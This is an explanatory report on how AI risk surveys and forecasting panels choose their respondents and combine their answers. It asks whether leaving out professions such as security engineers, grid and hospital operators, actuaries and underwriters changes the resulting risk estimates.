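# Which professions are missing from AI risk surveys and forecasting panels, and whether it matters

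## What is AI risk elicitation, and when does a profession count as missing?

AI risk elicitation is the collection of people's judgements, usually as probabilities, about the harm that artificial intelligence might do. It is a form of expert elicitation, which analysts in nuclear safety, conservation, food safety and health care use when data are too scarce to settle a question. The results tend to reach the public as single figures, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe by a given year. Machine-learning researchers, AI company staff, economists, policy researchers and forecasters with strong track records supply most of these figures. Security engineers, who defend or attack computer systems, supply far fewer. So do operators (who run power grids, hospitals or data centres and handle their failures), actuaries (who estimate losses for insurers and pension funds) and underwriters (who decide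 whether an insurer accepts a risk, and at what price). Whether this imbalance distorts the figures depends partly on how analysts produce them and what they ask.

The figures rest on judgement because there is almost nothing to count. An insurer can check a model of flood losses against flood records. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, because none have happened and records of near misses are poor. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to test AI systems, indicate whether a system has an ability but not how often someone will do damage with it. It is also hard to work out from incident databases how much AI contributed to a given attack. Researchers use elicitation to fill the gap, though M. Granger Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* warns against treating it as a cheap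 alternative to doing the research.

### How analysts collect the judgements

The simplest format is a one-off survey. Researchers list the people who could be invited (the sampling frame), send them all the same questionnaire and combine the replies. A survey can reach thousands of people, but they never see each other's reasons, so they can't correct each other's misreadings of a question. A repeated panel questions the same people at intervals, which makes it easier to tell whether the results changed because people changed their minds or because different people answered. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) does this monthly with 339 experts.

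A Delphi study runs in several rounds. Participants answer anonymously, so that a famous name carries no extra weight. They then see the others' answers and reasons, and may revise their own. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces the method's core principles of repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction to Dalkey and Helmer's 1963 work. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) took 272 experts through three such rounds in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

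Several AI risk projects use a variant called IDEA, short for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe it in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (2018). Each expert first investigates the question alone and gives a private answer. For a quantity, the expert states the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally how sure they are that the true value lies between the first two numbers. For the probability of a single event, the expert skips the last step. The best guess comes after the lowest and highest values because people who name a best guess first tend to stay close to it.

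Experts choose different confidence levels for their ranges, so the analyst stretches or shrinks the ranges to a common level, usually 80% or 90%. The lower bound becomes B − (B − L) × S/C, where B is the best guess, L the lowest value, S the common level and C the expert's own confidence. An expert with a best guess of 10, a lowest value of 4 and 60% confidence gets a lower bound of 10 − 6 × 80/60 = 2 at the 80% level. The experts then see everyone's ranges under codenames and discuss them with a facilitator. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and bring out evidence, not to produce agreement. Each expert then gives a second answer in private, and the analyst averages these second answers.

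Hemming and colleagues describe a group that estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one participant put it at 0.50 or lower, but the remaining estimate was so high that it raised the average to 10.16. After discussion, three people revised their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true value of 0.14.

In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for near-term events, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. This is the only one of the formats with a built-in test of accuracy. It works well for questions about next year's elections but badly for questions about the end of the century.

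In the last format, experts estimate the inputs to a risk model but not the total risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks a type of cyberattack into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack. Experts then estimate how each input would change with better AI. In a typical question, they are told the hardest coding task that an imagined AI system can solve and estimate how likely a criminal group with access to that system would be to develop a certain kind of malware. A computer simulation combines the answers into an estimate of yearly damage.

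Risk elicitation is slow. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) count ten risk factors at five levels of AI ability for one risk model, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. That requires 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and a written reason, over at least two rounds. Incident responders may well find this harder to fit around their jobs than academics do.

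### What it means for an estimate to be good

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Events that a well-calibrated person puts at 10% happen about one time in ten. Tournament organisers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25.

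Suppose two forecasters give probabilities for four events, one of which occurs. The cautious forecaster gives each event 25%. The squared gaps are 0.5625 for the event that occurred and 0.0625 for each of the other three, and the score is their average, 0.1875. The bolder forecaster gives 70% to the event that occurred and 10% to each of the others, and scores 0.03. The cautious forecaster was perfectly calibrated, since one event in four occurred, but those forecasts did not help identify which one. They lacked what *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) calls resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not.

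The score is much less useful for rare disasters. If one person gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 5%, and it does not occur, they score 0.0001 and 0.0025. The scores barely differ, even though one estimate was five times the other. It would take many comparable questions to tell the two people apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND, 2026) notes that even forecasts of when highly capable AI will arrive have too few settled cases for anyone to check calibration.

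Without a score to go by, organisers have to choose people on other grounds. A domain expert is chosen for knowledge of the subject, whatever their forecasting record. A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of top accuracy in geopolitical tournaments, although *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the criteria vary between studies. Fields disagree about whom to prefer. In health care, *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* favours people who know the quantity in question over people with training in probability. Hemming and colleagues, however, report that age, experience, publications and peer recommendations are very poor guides to who will judge well, and that the best guide, past performance on similar questions, is rarely available. They advise recruiting 10 to 20 people who can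 understand the questions and vigorously pursuing diversity, including diversity of specialisation. A group that small might include one or two people from a given profession.

### From many answers to one

Analysts combine many answers into a single figure, the pooled estimate, which depends on the rule they use. If five people put the chance of a disaster at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 15.6%.

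The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum divided by five, 15.6%. For the geometric mean of odds, the analyst turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), which gives 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.0526, 0.111 and 1.5. The fifth root of their product is about 0.071, which converts back to a probability of 6.6% (0.071/1.071). The table shows what happens when one of the five people changes their answer.

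| Five answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 60% | 5% | 15.6% | 6.6% |
| 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% | 5% | 7.6% | 4.7% |
| 0.01%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 60% | 5% | 15.4% | 2.7% |

One very high answer raises the mean a lot, while one answer close to zero barely changes the mean but cuts the geometric mean of odds by more than half. The median stays the same in both cases, and in the starfish example it would also have stayed at 0.50 or below before any discussion. A few alarmed or dismissive newcomers could therefore change one study's headline figure but not another's, even if both studies had asked the same people.

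No rule for combining people's estimates is correct for every purpose. Hemming and colleagues use the mean because it is simple and participants understand it, though they acknowledge that it did worse than a more complex method in two large comparisons. Some analysts give more weight to people who have done well on test questions.

### Three different things to estimate

A question such as "how likely is an AI catastrophe by 2035?" rolls at least three estimates into one: how capable AI will be, how likely a given harm is once AI has that capability, and how large the loss would be. Jackson and colleagues insist on the difference between the first two. Capabilities, they write, are sources of risk and not risks in themselves, because harm also depends on what attackers want and how well their targets can defend themselves. Murray and colleagues quote a formula that makes the split explicit:

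P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given the misuse)

Multiplying the result by the size of the loss gives the expected loss. Suppose the capability has a 50% chance of arriving, the chance of a disaster once it has arrived is 4%, and the disaster would cost $200 billion. The probability of disaster is 2%, and the expected loss is $4 billion. If the 4% should have been 0.4%, the correct expected loss is $400 million, and a better estimate of the 50% would not fix that error.

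A profession may know a great deal about one of these terms and little about the others. Machine-learning researchers have the best view of what the next systems will be able to do, though their forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Security engineers see how often attacks succeed against real defences. Operators know whether a hospital can keep treating patients with its computers down. Actuaries and underwriters work with the cost of past losses and how far the worst exceeded the typical ones.

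Murray and colleagues split the question so that each profession answers only its own part, but they concede that finer steps can reduce accuracy. People can often judge well whether a type of attack would succeed overall, and a list of steps will leave out some of the ways it could. Two experts estimating neighbouring steps may also picture different attacks, in which case the product of their estimates describes neither. Professional knowledge alone may not be enough. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that useful estimates need people who know both the risk domain and AI, and that such people are rare.

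### Three ways to be missing

A profession can be absent because nobody in the sampling frame practises it, often as a result of an eligibility rule that looks neutral. To join the panel that Saeri and colleagues assembled, a person needed either at least two years in a relevant role (for example at an AI laboratory, a governance or safety organisation, or a think tank) or three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. An actuary who prices cyber insurance or an engineer who keeps a power grid running would usually have neither.

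Members of a profession can also be invited and not respond. In the two recruitment channels that Saeri and colleagues could track, 163 of 826 invited people (about 20%) completed the survey. This can bias the results, because people willing to spend hours on AI risk are probably already interested in it, and Saeri and colleagues suspect that people who volunteer are more worried than average. Experts can also drop out partway through, and under the IDEA protocol the final figure excludes those who leave after the first round.

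A profession can also count as missing when too few of its members take part for their answers to be reported separately. If five underwriters answer a survey, their median is one person's answer, so a careful analyst will group them into a broader category such as "industry". Their answers still count towards the total, but readers can't find out whether underwriters differ from anyone else. Even large studies can have few respondents in each group. In the Saeri panel, between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, before any split by profession.

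The remedy depends on why a profession is missing. If the sampling frame excludes it, the survey needs a new eligibility rule, because sending more invitations from the same list won't reach it. If people in the profession were invited but few responded, the remedy is payment or a shorter questionnaire. If the numbers are small, the remedy is to invite more people from that profession than its share of the population would suggest.

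### Three senses of "it matters"

Knol and colleagues (2010), in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, write that the choice of experts can greatly affect the outcome of an elicitation and whether the wider community accepts it. A missing profession matters in the weakest sense if adding its members would change the pooled estimate. Anyone can test this by repeating the survey with the new group included, but a change from 5% to 9%, for example, could make the estimate less accurate.

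A stronger claim is that the estimate becomes more accurate. Supporting that claim requires outcomes to score forecasts against or, failing that, evidence from related questions that have outcomes. For AI catastrophes, there are no outcomes yet and few related questions that have them. Sarma and colleagues nonetheless recommend bringing in more disciplines to expose blind spots. They suggest econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and complex systems researchers, all of which are research occupations.

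To a government or a company, a missing profession matters if including it would change a decision, and the answer can differ from those under the other two senses. Where a rule sets a limit, a change in an estimate has an effect only if it crosses the limit. American aviation regulators, for instance, require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, so a design fails whether the estimate is three per billion or five. Sarma and colleagues add that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would lower that chance.

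Conversely, an operator might agree with everyone else's 5% but point out that one cheap manual override would prevent most of the damage. That would change the sensible course of action but not the pooled estimate, which describes the world without the override.

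## Who has been asked about AI risk so far?

Around 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. His questions included when computers would match an adult human and how great the risk was that machines would eventually take over human affairs. Thousands of people have since answered similar questions, and most of them were also professional researchers.

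*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll run in 2012 and 2013, and cites Michie's poll as a forerunner. In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the results. Also in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and domain experts estimated the chances of several kinds of catastrophe. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and Saeri and colleagues at MIT began a Delphi study.

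| Exercise | When | Respondents | Where the organisers found them | Who they are | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 | Conferences, a Greek AI association, a list of the 100 most cited AI authors | AI researchers, philosophers and theorists of AI | 31% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | June–August 2022 | 738 | A random half of those who published at two AI conferences in 2021 | AI researchers | 17% |
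| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 2022 | 162 | Forecasting records, knowledge of a particular risk | Superforecasters; specialists in AI, nuclear, biological and existential risk | – |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | October 2023 | 2,778 | Everyone with a working email address who published at six AI venues in 2022 | AI researchers | 15% |
| LEAP | Monthly since June 2025 | 339 experts | Citation rankings, conferences, AI companies, think tanks, referrals | Computer scientists, economists, AI company staff, policy researchers | About 7% of the people on the lists |
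| MIT Delphi | September–November 2025 | 272 | A database of experts, referrals, self-nomination, professional networks | Mostly academics and other researchers | 20% where known |

None of these exercises has a category for security engineers, operators, actuaries or underwriters. Some people in these jobs may have taken part under another label, and the only way to find out is to check how the organisers built each list.

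### Polls of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to four groups. The first was 88 people who had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most of them did no technical work, and many doubted claims of easy progress. The second was 111 people at two Oxford conferences in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. The other two were the roughly 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

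The response rates for the four groups were 49%, 65%, 10% and 29%. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences behind the first two groups, so those people knew who was asking. As a result, the two conference groups made up 36% of the people invited but 68% of the responses, counting anyone who belonged to two groups once in each. The headline figures still referred to "experts" in general.

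Later surveys avoided this by using publication lists instead of personal connections. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from five conferences and a journal and found email addresses for 92% of them. Removing addresses that did not work left 18,459 potential respondents. In a pilot, offering $50 clearly raised the response rate compared with offering nothing, so they offered it to everyone. They also sent at least four reminders. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that it would not especially attract people with strong feelings about AI risk.

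The 15% response rate is normal for a survey this large. Grace and colleagues compared 369 respondents with 589 people who did not reply. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. Very few respondents seem to have had an agenda, since only about one in ten had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

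These checks were for bias within the list, and Grace and colleagues found little that would change their results much. The checks don't cover people who were never on the list. Only people who had published at one of the six venues were eligible, so a security engineer who had spent twenty years dealing with break-ins at banks would have qualified only if they had also published there, for example with a paper about fooling image classifiers.

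The respondents nevertheless answered questions about other people's work. Grace and colleagues asked them when machines would be able to do the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople. They also asked about installing the electrical wiring in a new house and about finding and patching a security flaw in an open-source project with over 100,000 users. Somebody who patches such flaws for a living would know better what that last task involves, though perhaps not how fast AI is improving at it. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers may lack forecasting skill and may know little about the non-technical factors that affect the course of AI.

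Other surveys have used similar lists. Grace and colleagues mention one from 2019, in which 524 of 2,652 people who had published at two machine-learning conferences took part (20%). In another, from 2022, 327 people took part from a target population of 6,323 researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences (5%). A third, from 2023, included 216 computer science professors. For University College London's survey of AI researchers, O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) searched the literature more broadly, using the subject codes attached to publications. That should reach researchers who apply AI in fields such as medicine or engineering and never attend the big conferences, but only if they have published.

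### The tournament of 2022

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, according to Grace and colleagues, 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear or biological risk, and 15 specialists in existential risk generally (threats to humanity's survival) estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The nuclear and biological specialists took part because the tournament also covered those dangers. This was one of the few times that people who study other catastrophes have estimated the risk from AI.

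Readers can't easily tell from these labels what anyone did for a living. "Nuclear" could describe someone who runs a reactor or someone who studies arms control, and the two know very different things about how complicated systems fail. Superforecasters earn that title through accuracy, whatever their job, so they could include an actuary or a network engineer, but the published groups would not show it.

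### How LEAP built its lists

Murphy and colleagues wanted to go beyond AI researchers and include the prominent people whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult about AI. They chose four communities: computer scientists, economists, AI industry professionals and policy professionals. They drew up an initial list for each community and extended it when too few people responded.

| Community | Initial list | Extended list | Took part | Share of extended list | Respondents by current job |
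|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% | 76 |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% | 68 |
| AI industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% | 76 |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% | 119 |
| Total | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% | 339 |

The fourth column sorts participants by the list they came from, and the last column by what they do now. Someone who got onto the computer science list through a famous paper but has since joined an AI company counts as industry in the last column. The totals differ by 59, probably largely because the lists leave out people who joined through a referral.

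To find computer scientists, Murphy and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, for AI papers published since 2012 with at least 30 citations. They added up each author's citations and invited the 200 people with the most. To reach beyond established names, they added 100 highly cited authors who had started publishing within the previous twelve years, and lead authors whose papers reviewers had rated highest at two major conferences. The extended list also included professors from ten leading university departments and more highly cited authors.

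The economists came mainly from RePEc, a similar database for economics. Murphy and colleagues searched it for work on AI, technological change and growth, and kept the 323 people who had at least 400 citations or worked at one of the top 50 institutions. They added 60 current and former members of the US Economic Experts Panel, a group of prominent economists from all parts of the discipline. The extension covered speakers and attendees at events on the economics of AI, including some organised by OpenAI and the regional Federal Reserve banks.

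For the policy group, the researchers combined two published lists of think tanks that work on AI, which gave them 62 institutions or programmes, and picked five research staff at random from each where they could. They later invited more people from institutions where few had replied. Of the 119 policy respondents, 75 work for 17 organisations, including Brookings, RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The group therefore consists mostly of people who write about what governments should do. The researchers had no separate list for recruiting the civil servants and regulators who would have to carry out such policies.

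Two smaller sources spanned these communities. One was *TIME* magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI for 2023 and 2024, which named 173 different people. Murphy and colleagues assigned them to the four communities and left out anyone who did not fit. The other was referrals from invitees, who could each suggest two people likely to agree with them, two likely to disagree, and others. These referrals led to 172 more invitations.

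Asking for people who disagree is a sensible way to stop a panel from filling up with friends. But each person suggested also had to meet the requirements for one of the existing lists or have more than 1,000 academic citations (300 for a doctoral student or postgraduate researcher). An underwriter with thirty years' experience of pricing cyber insurance would almost certainly not have qualified, even if an economist had recommended them.

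### What "industry" means

LEAP's "industry" list draws only on AI companies and has two parts. For the first, Murphy and colleagues identified 20 leading AI developers, based on their models' performance and the computing power used to train them, then found 209 people credited as core contributors to those models. For the second, they randomly chose engineering and research staff from privately held AI companies that had raised at least $500 million, such as Databricks, Waymo and the weapons maker Anduril. They had hoped for 550 people but could identify only 370.

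The industry respondents also look a lot like academics. Of the 76, 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and another 21 have worked on other leading models or for other large AI companies. Most of the remaining 35 came from the computer science list or through referrals. The median citation count is 9,100 among the 59% of the industry group for whom counts are available, compared with 7,100 among the computer scientists. Those without a citation record are presumably less cited, which would make the median for the whole industry group lower, but many of its members have clearly had distinguished research careers.

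A random draw of engineers could have picked some practitioners, because AI companies employ people to defend their networks and keep their data centres running. Their answers would then be part of the industry median. But they would know about security at a company with plenty of money and an unusual number of skilled staff, not at a hospital with two IT technicians. Murphy and colleagues had no list that would have led them to such a hospital.

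### Who accepted LEAP's invitation

Only 3.5% of the people on the extended industry list took part, compared with 10.9% of those on the policy list. Staff at the leading AI developers made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who responded in the first month. Grace and colleagues had also found that company employees were less likely to take part. Neither study establishes the reason. People in companies may be busier, or they may worry about revealing something confidential, and both explanations would also apply to insurers and security firms.

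Policy researchers think about AI's effects as part of their job. The panel also attracted people with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has put a lot of money into work on AI risk. These people made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who responded. The definition was deliberately broad and included anyone whose work focused on AI safety.

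Murphy and colleagues correct for these differences by giving more weight to the lab employees who responded and less to respondents with ties to effective altruism. They also give each of the four communities a quarter of the total weight. This keeps the large policy group from dominating the combined expert figure, but it also fixes the make-up of that figure in advance. A profession outside these four has no share of its own, and weighting can't create one because there are no answers to weight.

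Pay is unlikely to deter experts. They receive $2,000 for a year of monthly surveys, or about $167 each. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, so the pay is roughly $227 an hour. The long commitment may put people off, since Murphy and colleagues plan to continue for at least three years. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second months, then by only 4% the month after.

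LEAP also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The public sample is large enough that it probably includes a few people who run computer networks or handle insurance claims, but their answers count as public opinion. Murphy and colleagues adjust this group for characteristics including age, income, education and political party, but not for occupation.

### Four routes into the MIT panel

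The MIT Delphi was easier to enter. Saeri and colleagues emailed people from a database they had compiled from conference attendees, published authors and professional referrals, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. They also approached people through professional networks and posted a public form where anyone could nominate themselves.

The 20% response rate covers only the database and the nominations, which together produced 163 participants. The other 109 people, or 40% of the panel, must have come through the public form or the networks. There is no response rate for them because nobody knows how many people saw the form or heard about the study.

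An underwriter could have filled in the form, but to join the panel would still have needed either three research contributions or two years of work in AI risk. Of the 272 panellists, 269 met the work requirement and 231 met the research requirement. Only 41 (15%) qualified on work experience alone.

Saeri and colleagues know the type of employer for 227 of the panellists.

| Type of organisation | Panellists | Share |
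|---|---|---|
| University | 102 | 45% |
| Other research organisation | 54 | 24% |
| Other company | 30 | 13% |
| Other organisation | 20 | 9% |
| Government | 12 | 5% |
| Frontier AI company | 9 | 4% |

More than two thirds of the panel work at universities or other research organisations, and very few work at companies that develop the most advanced AI. Insurers, banks, security firms and electricity companies would come under "other company", along with firms that sell software for managing AI. The panel also comes largely from rich countries. Of the 211 people whose region is known, 79% live in North America or Europe.

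### Counting insurers, banks and security firms

The published paper names many panellists as contributing authors and lists their affiliations, which allows a more detailed breakdown of these categories. The count below sorts 181 of these panellists by the name of their employer.

| Affiliation | Panellists |
|---|---|
| Insurance: Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | 1 |
| Banks: Commonwealth Bank of Australia (2), General Bank of Canada (1) | 3 |
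| Security: Cisco AI Defense, Z-CERT | 2 |
| Infrastructure: the telecoms operator MTN | 1 |
| "Independent" | 39 |
| Everyone else, mostly universities, research institutes and AI governance organisations | 135 |

Seven of the 181 people (about 4%) work for an insurer, a bank, a security organisation or an infrastructure operator. None lists a power, water or transport company or a hospital as their affiliation. The only insurer specialises in AI, so it is a poor guide to what the rest of the insurance industry thinks. Two of the three bank employees work for Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded the study. The bank reviewed the design, but Saeri and colleagues state that it did not influence the data or the analysis.

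It is also hard to tell what people do from their employer's name. An employee of an insurer could be an actuary, a lawyer or a software developer. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the study, describes the panellists from financial services and other large companies as AI risk and governance practitioners. This suggests that they decide matters such as how a bank may use AI. Their knowledge is valuable, but it differs from that of the person who restores the payment system after it fails.

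The biggest uncertainty is how many of the 39 people who call themselves independent are practitioners. One says their research is on cybersecurity, privacy and AI governance, and the others give no detail. Some could be retired engineers or freelance penetration testers (people whom companies pay to break into their systems). Others could be researchers between jobs, or employees whose company did not want its name on the paper. If all 39 were practitioners, the share of practitioners would rise from 4% to about 25%. The true figure is probably much closer to 4%, given that 85% of the whole panel had at least three substantial research contributions. About a third of the panel is not in the author list, and these people are either thanked by name or chose to stay anonymous.

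Far more panellists reported expertise in a subject than have a job in it. When Saeri and colleagues asked about areas of expertise, 103 people (38%) chose the security of AI systems and 84 (31%) chose cyberattacks and weapons. Four of the named panellists belong to the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, more than give a security firm or response team as their affiliation. A researcher there may know the literature on attacks better than any incident responder, but is less likely to have a sense of how often organisations ignore a warning or how long a recovery takes when the backups turn out to be useless.

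The panel then rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy were to AI risks, including health care, finance and insurance, and a combined sector of trade, transport and utilities. For most of these sectors, the ratings come from people who study AI, and very few of them work in the sector. Saeri and colleagues let participants rate only the risks they knew about, but set no similar rule for sectors. An expert on AI-generated disinformation could therefore rate its effects on a hospital without having worked in one.

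Some of the contributing authors have also done other work on AI risk. Saeri and colleagues based their scale for the severity of harm partly on one by Simon Mylius. Malcolm Murray led the work on risk modelling that splits a cyberattack into steps, and Krystal Jackson and Deepika Raman wrote about the 22-person workshop on open problems in risk modelling. The overlap isn't improper, and it would be odd to leave out people who have thought hard about the question, but it makes separate studies of AI risk less independent of each other than they look.

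### Why the lists look like this

The simplest reason is that researchers are easy to find. Academic papers include names and often email addresses, and citation counts are public. Company staff are harder to reach. Murphy and colleagues used Crunchbase, a database of companies, to find engineers, but it had no contact details for three of the ten best-funded AI companies or for seven of the next twenty, so those companies dropped out of that part of the list. A survey of incident responders would have this problem more often, since many employers prefer not to publicize who protects their systems.

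This explanation works less well for actuaries. They have professional associations with membership lists, and Müller and Bostrom surveyed the Greek association's members through its mailing list, although only 10% replied. If no general AI risk study has surveyed actuaries this way, it is more likely because nobody thought of them as AI experts.

A published citation rule, such as "the 200 most cited authors", also makes it hard to accuse the organisers of choosing people who share their views, which was a fair worry about polls of conference guests. But citations measure influence on other academics. OpenAlex does not record an underwriter's decisions about policies or the accidents an operator prevents, so a rule that is fair among researchers excludes most other people.

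Survey organisers also want to compare results over time. When Grace and colleagues went from two venues to six, they had to check whether people from the new venues held different views, because otherwise a change in who was surveyed could have been mistaken for a change of opinion. The two groups held similar views. Adding a new profession would make such comparisons harder, particularly if its members disagreed with everyone else. Organisers of a long-running survey therefore have a good reason to keep surveying the same groups, even if they would choose different ones today.

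Murphy and colleagues give the further reason that they want to know the views of the experts policymakers consult. Their lists suit that purpose, since a minister about to hear from a Stanford professor and a think-tank researcher can use LEAP to check whether their views are typical. Readers can easily mistake this for an attempt to get the best possible estimate of the risk, which is a different purpose. If governments rarely ask grid operators about AI, a panel modelled on whom governments ask will also leave them out, and its results will give nobody a reason to start asking them.

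Habit is probably part of the reason too. The early polls were mainly about when machines would match human abilities, so the obvious people to ask were those who build such machines. The same questionnaires included questions about catastrophe, so the same people answered those. But the risk depends on more than how capable AI will become, and the organisers had chosen respondents for their knowledge of capability.

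Saeri and colleagues wanted people who could tell 24 types of AI risk apart, some of them quite technical, and doubted that generalists could. They had some reason to, since a hospital operator who has never heard of AI systems pursuing unintended goals may have no useful opinion on how likely that is. The case for leaving out generalists is weaker for a risk such as ransomware, where the operator knows the target and needs only a description of what the attacker's new tools can do.

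### Which professions are absent and which are few

Actuaries and underwriters come closest to being absent. No organiser drew up a list that would include them, and the only identifiable panellist from the insurance industry works at a company that insures AI. Operators of essential services are almost as poorly represented, with one telecoms employee. A few members of both professions might be among the superforecasters, the independents or the general public, but nobody can identify their answers.

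The surveys and panels include few security engineers, and not all of them can be identified. The named MIT panellists include two people at security organisations and one independent cybersecurity researcher, and LEAP's industry group may include some people who protect AI companies. Other researchers have asked security specialists narrower questions about cyberattacks in separate studies, but those specialists have contributed little to the broad estimates of catastrophe that reach the public.

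Government officials are also scarce, even though "policy" is a prominent category. The MIT panel has 12 people from government, and LEAP's policy list came from think tanks. An official who has run a vaccination campaign or handled a large blackout would know something about how quickly a state can respond to a disaster, which affects how large the loss would be.

Academic computer scientists are in every exercise, and economists have a quarter of the weight in LEAP. AI company staff have their own category in LEAP and are often invited to other exercises, but they reply less often than academics do. The organisers have not yet invited actuaries, underwriters or operators.

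## Do the groups already asked give different answers?

In LEAP's first three monthly surveys, in 2025, computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers gave much the same forecasts. This is the best evidence so far that a person's profession has little effect on what they expect from AI. However, people who debated the risk of human extinction for eight weeks still gave estimates that differed more than a hundredfold. The better guide to how a missing profession would answer depends on what the organisers asked and whom they compared.

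### Forecasts of AI progress

Murphy and colleagues picked out 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress. They compared all six pairs of the four professions on each forecast, making 408 comparisons. Only 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 20. The results don't support the common belief that economists are sceptical about AI and AI company staff are unusually optimistic.

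Murphy and colleagues warn that tests on groups this small have less power to detect real differences. They found that the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the median member of the public expected 12%. By a rough calculation, a gap that wide between the 76 computer scientists and the 68 economists would have been statistically significant about three times in four, and a gap half as wide only about one time in four. The surveys would therefore probably have detected large differences between professions, but could easily have missed moderate ones.

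Individual experts disagree a great deal. A quarter of them thought that generative AI would assist with 9% of American work hours or less in 2030, and another quarter thought 30% or more. Murphy and colleagues separate the differences between people from each person's own uncertainty. If one expert expects 10% and another expects 30%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 10 points, then each person's own variance is 100 and the variance between their central estimates is also 100, so each source contributes half of the total. The split across all of LEAP's questions was similar, with 51% of the variation between people and 49% from their own uncertainty. Profession predicts little of the variation between people.

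People with ties to effective altruism were overrepresented on the panel, and staff from top AI labs were underrepresented. When Murphy and colleagues corrected for these and other imbalances, the typical median forecast did not move, and the largest shift was 0.38 standard deviations. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the groups give similar answers, because such corrections barely move a median. Even if every lab employee had answered above the median, doubling their weight from 8% to 16% would have moved the median only to about the old 54th percentile.

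Superforecasters differed from the experts more often than the professions differed from each other. They expected less progress than the experts on 26% of the forecasts and more on 4%, and the two groups did not differ significantly on the other 69%. Some of the gaps were large. For example, the median superforecaster expected driverless cars to provide 8% of ride-hailing trips by 2030, less than half the experts' figure.

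The gap has since narrowed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on LEAP's eighth survey, held in April and May 2026, which repeated a question from the first. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 means the technology of the decade and 8 the technology of the century. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The two groups also nearly agree on when AI will outperform strong professionals at almost all desk work at a reasonable cost. If it happens this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

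Groups can agree and all be wrong. In the same survey, panellists forecast the longest software task that an AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The medians for experts, superforecasters and the public were all between 3 and 3.5 hours. All three were probably too low, because the evaluation group METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left.

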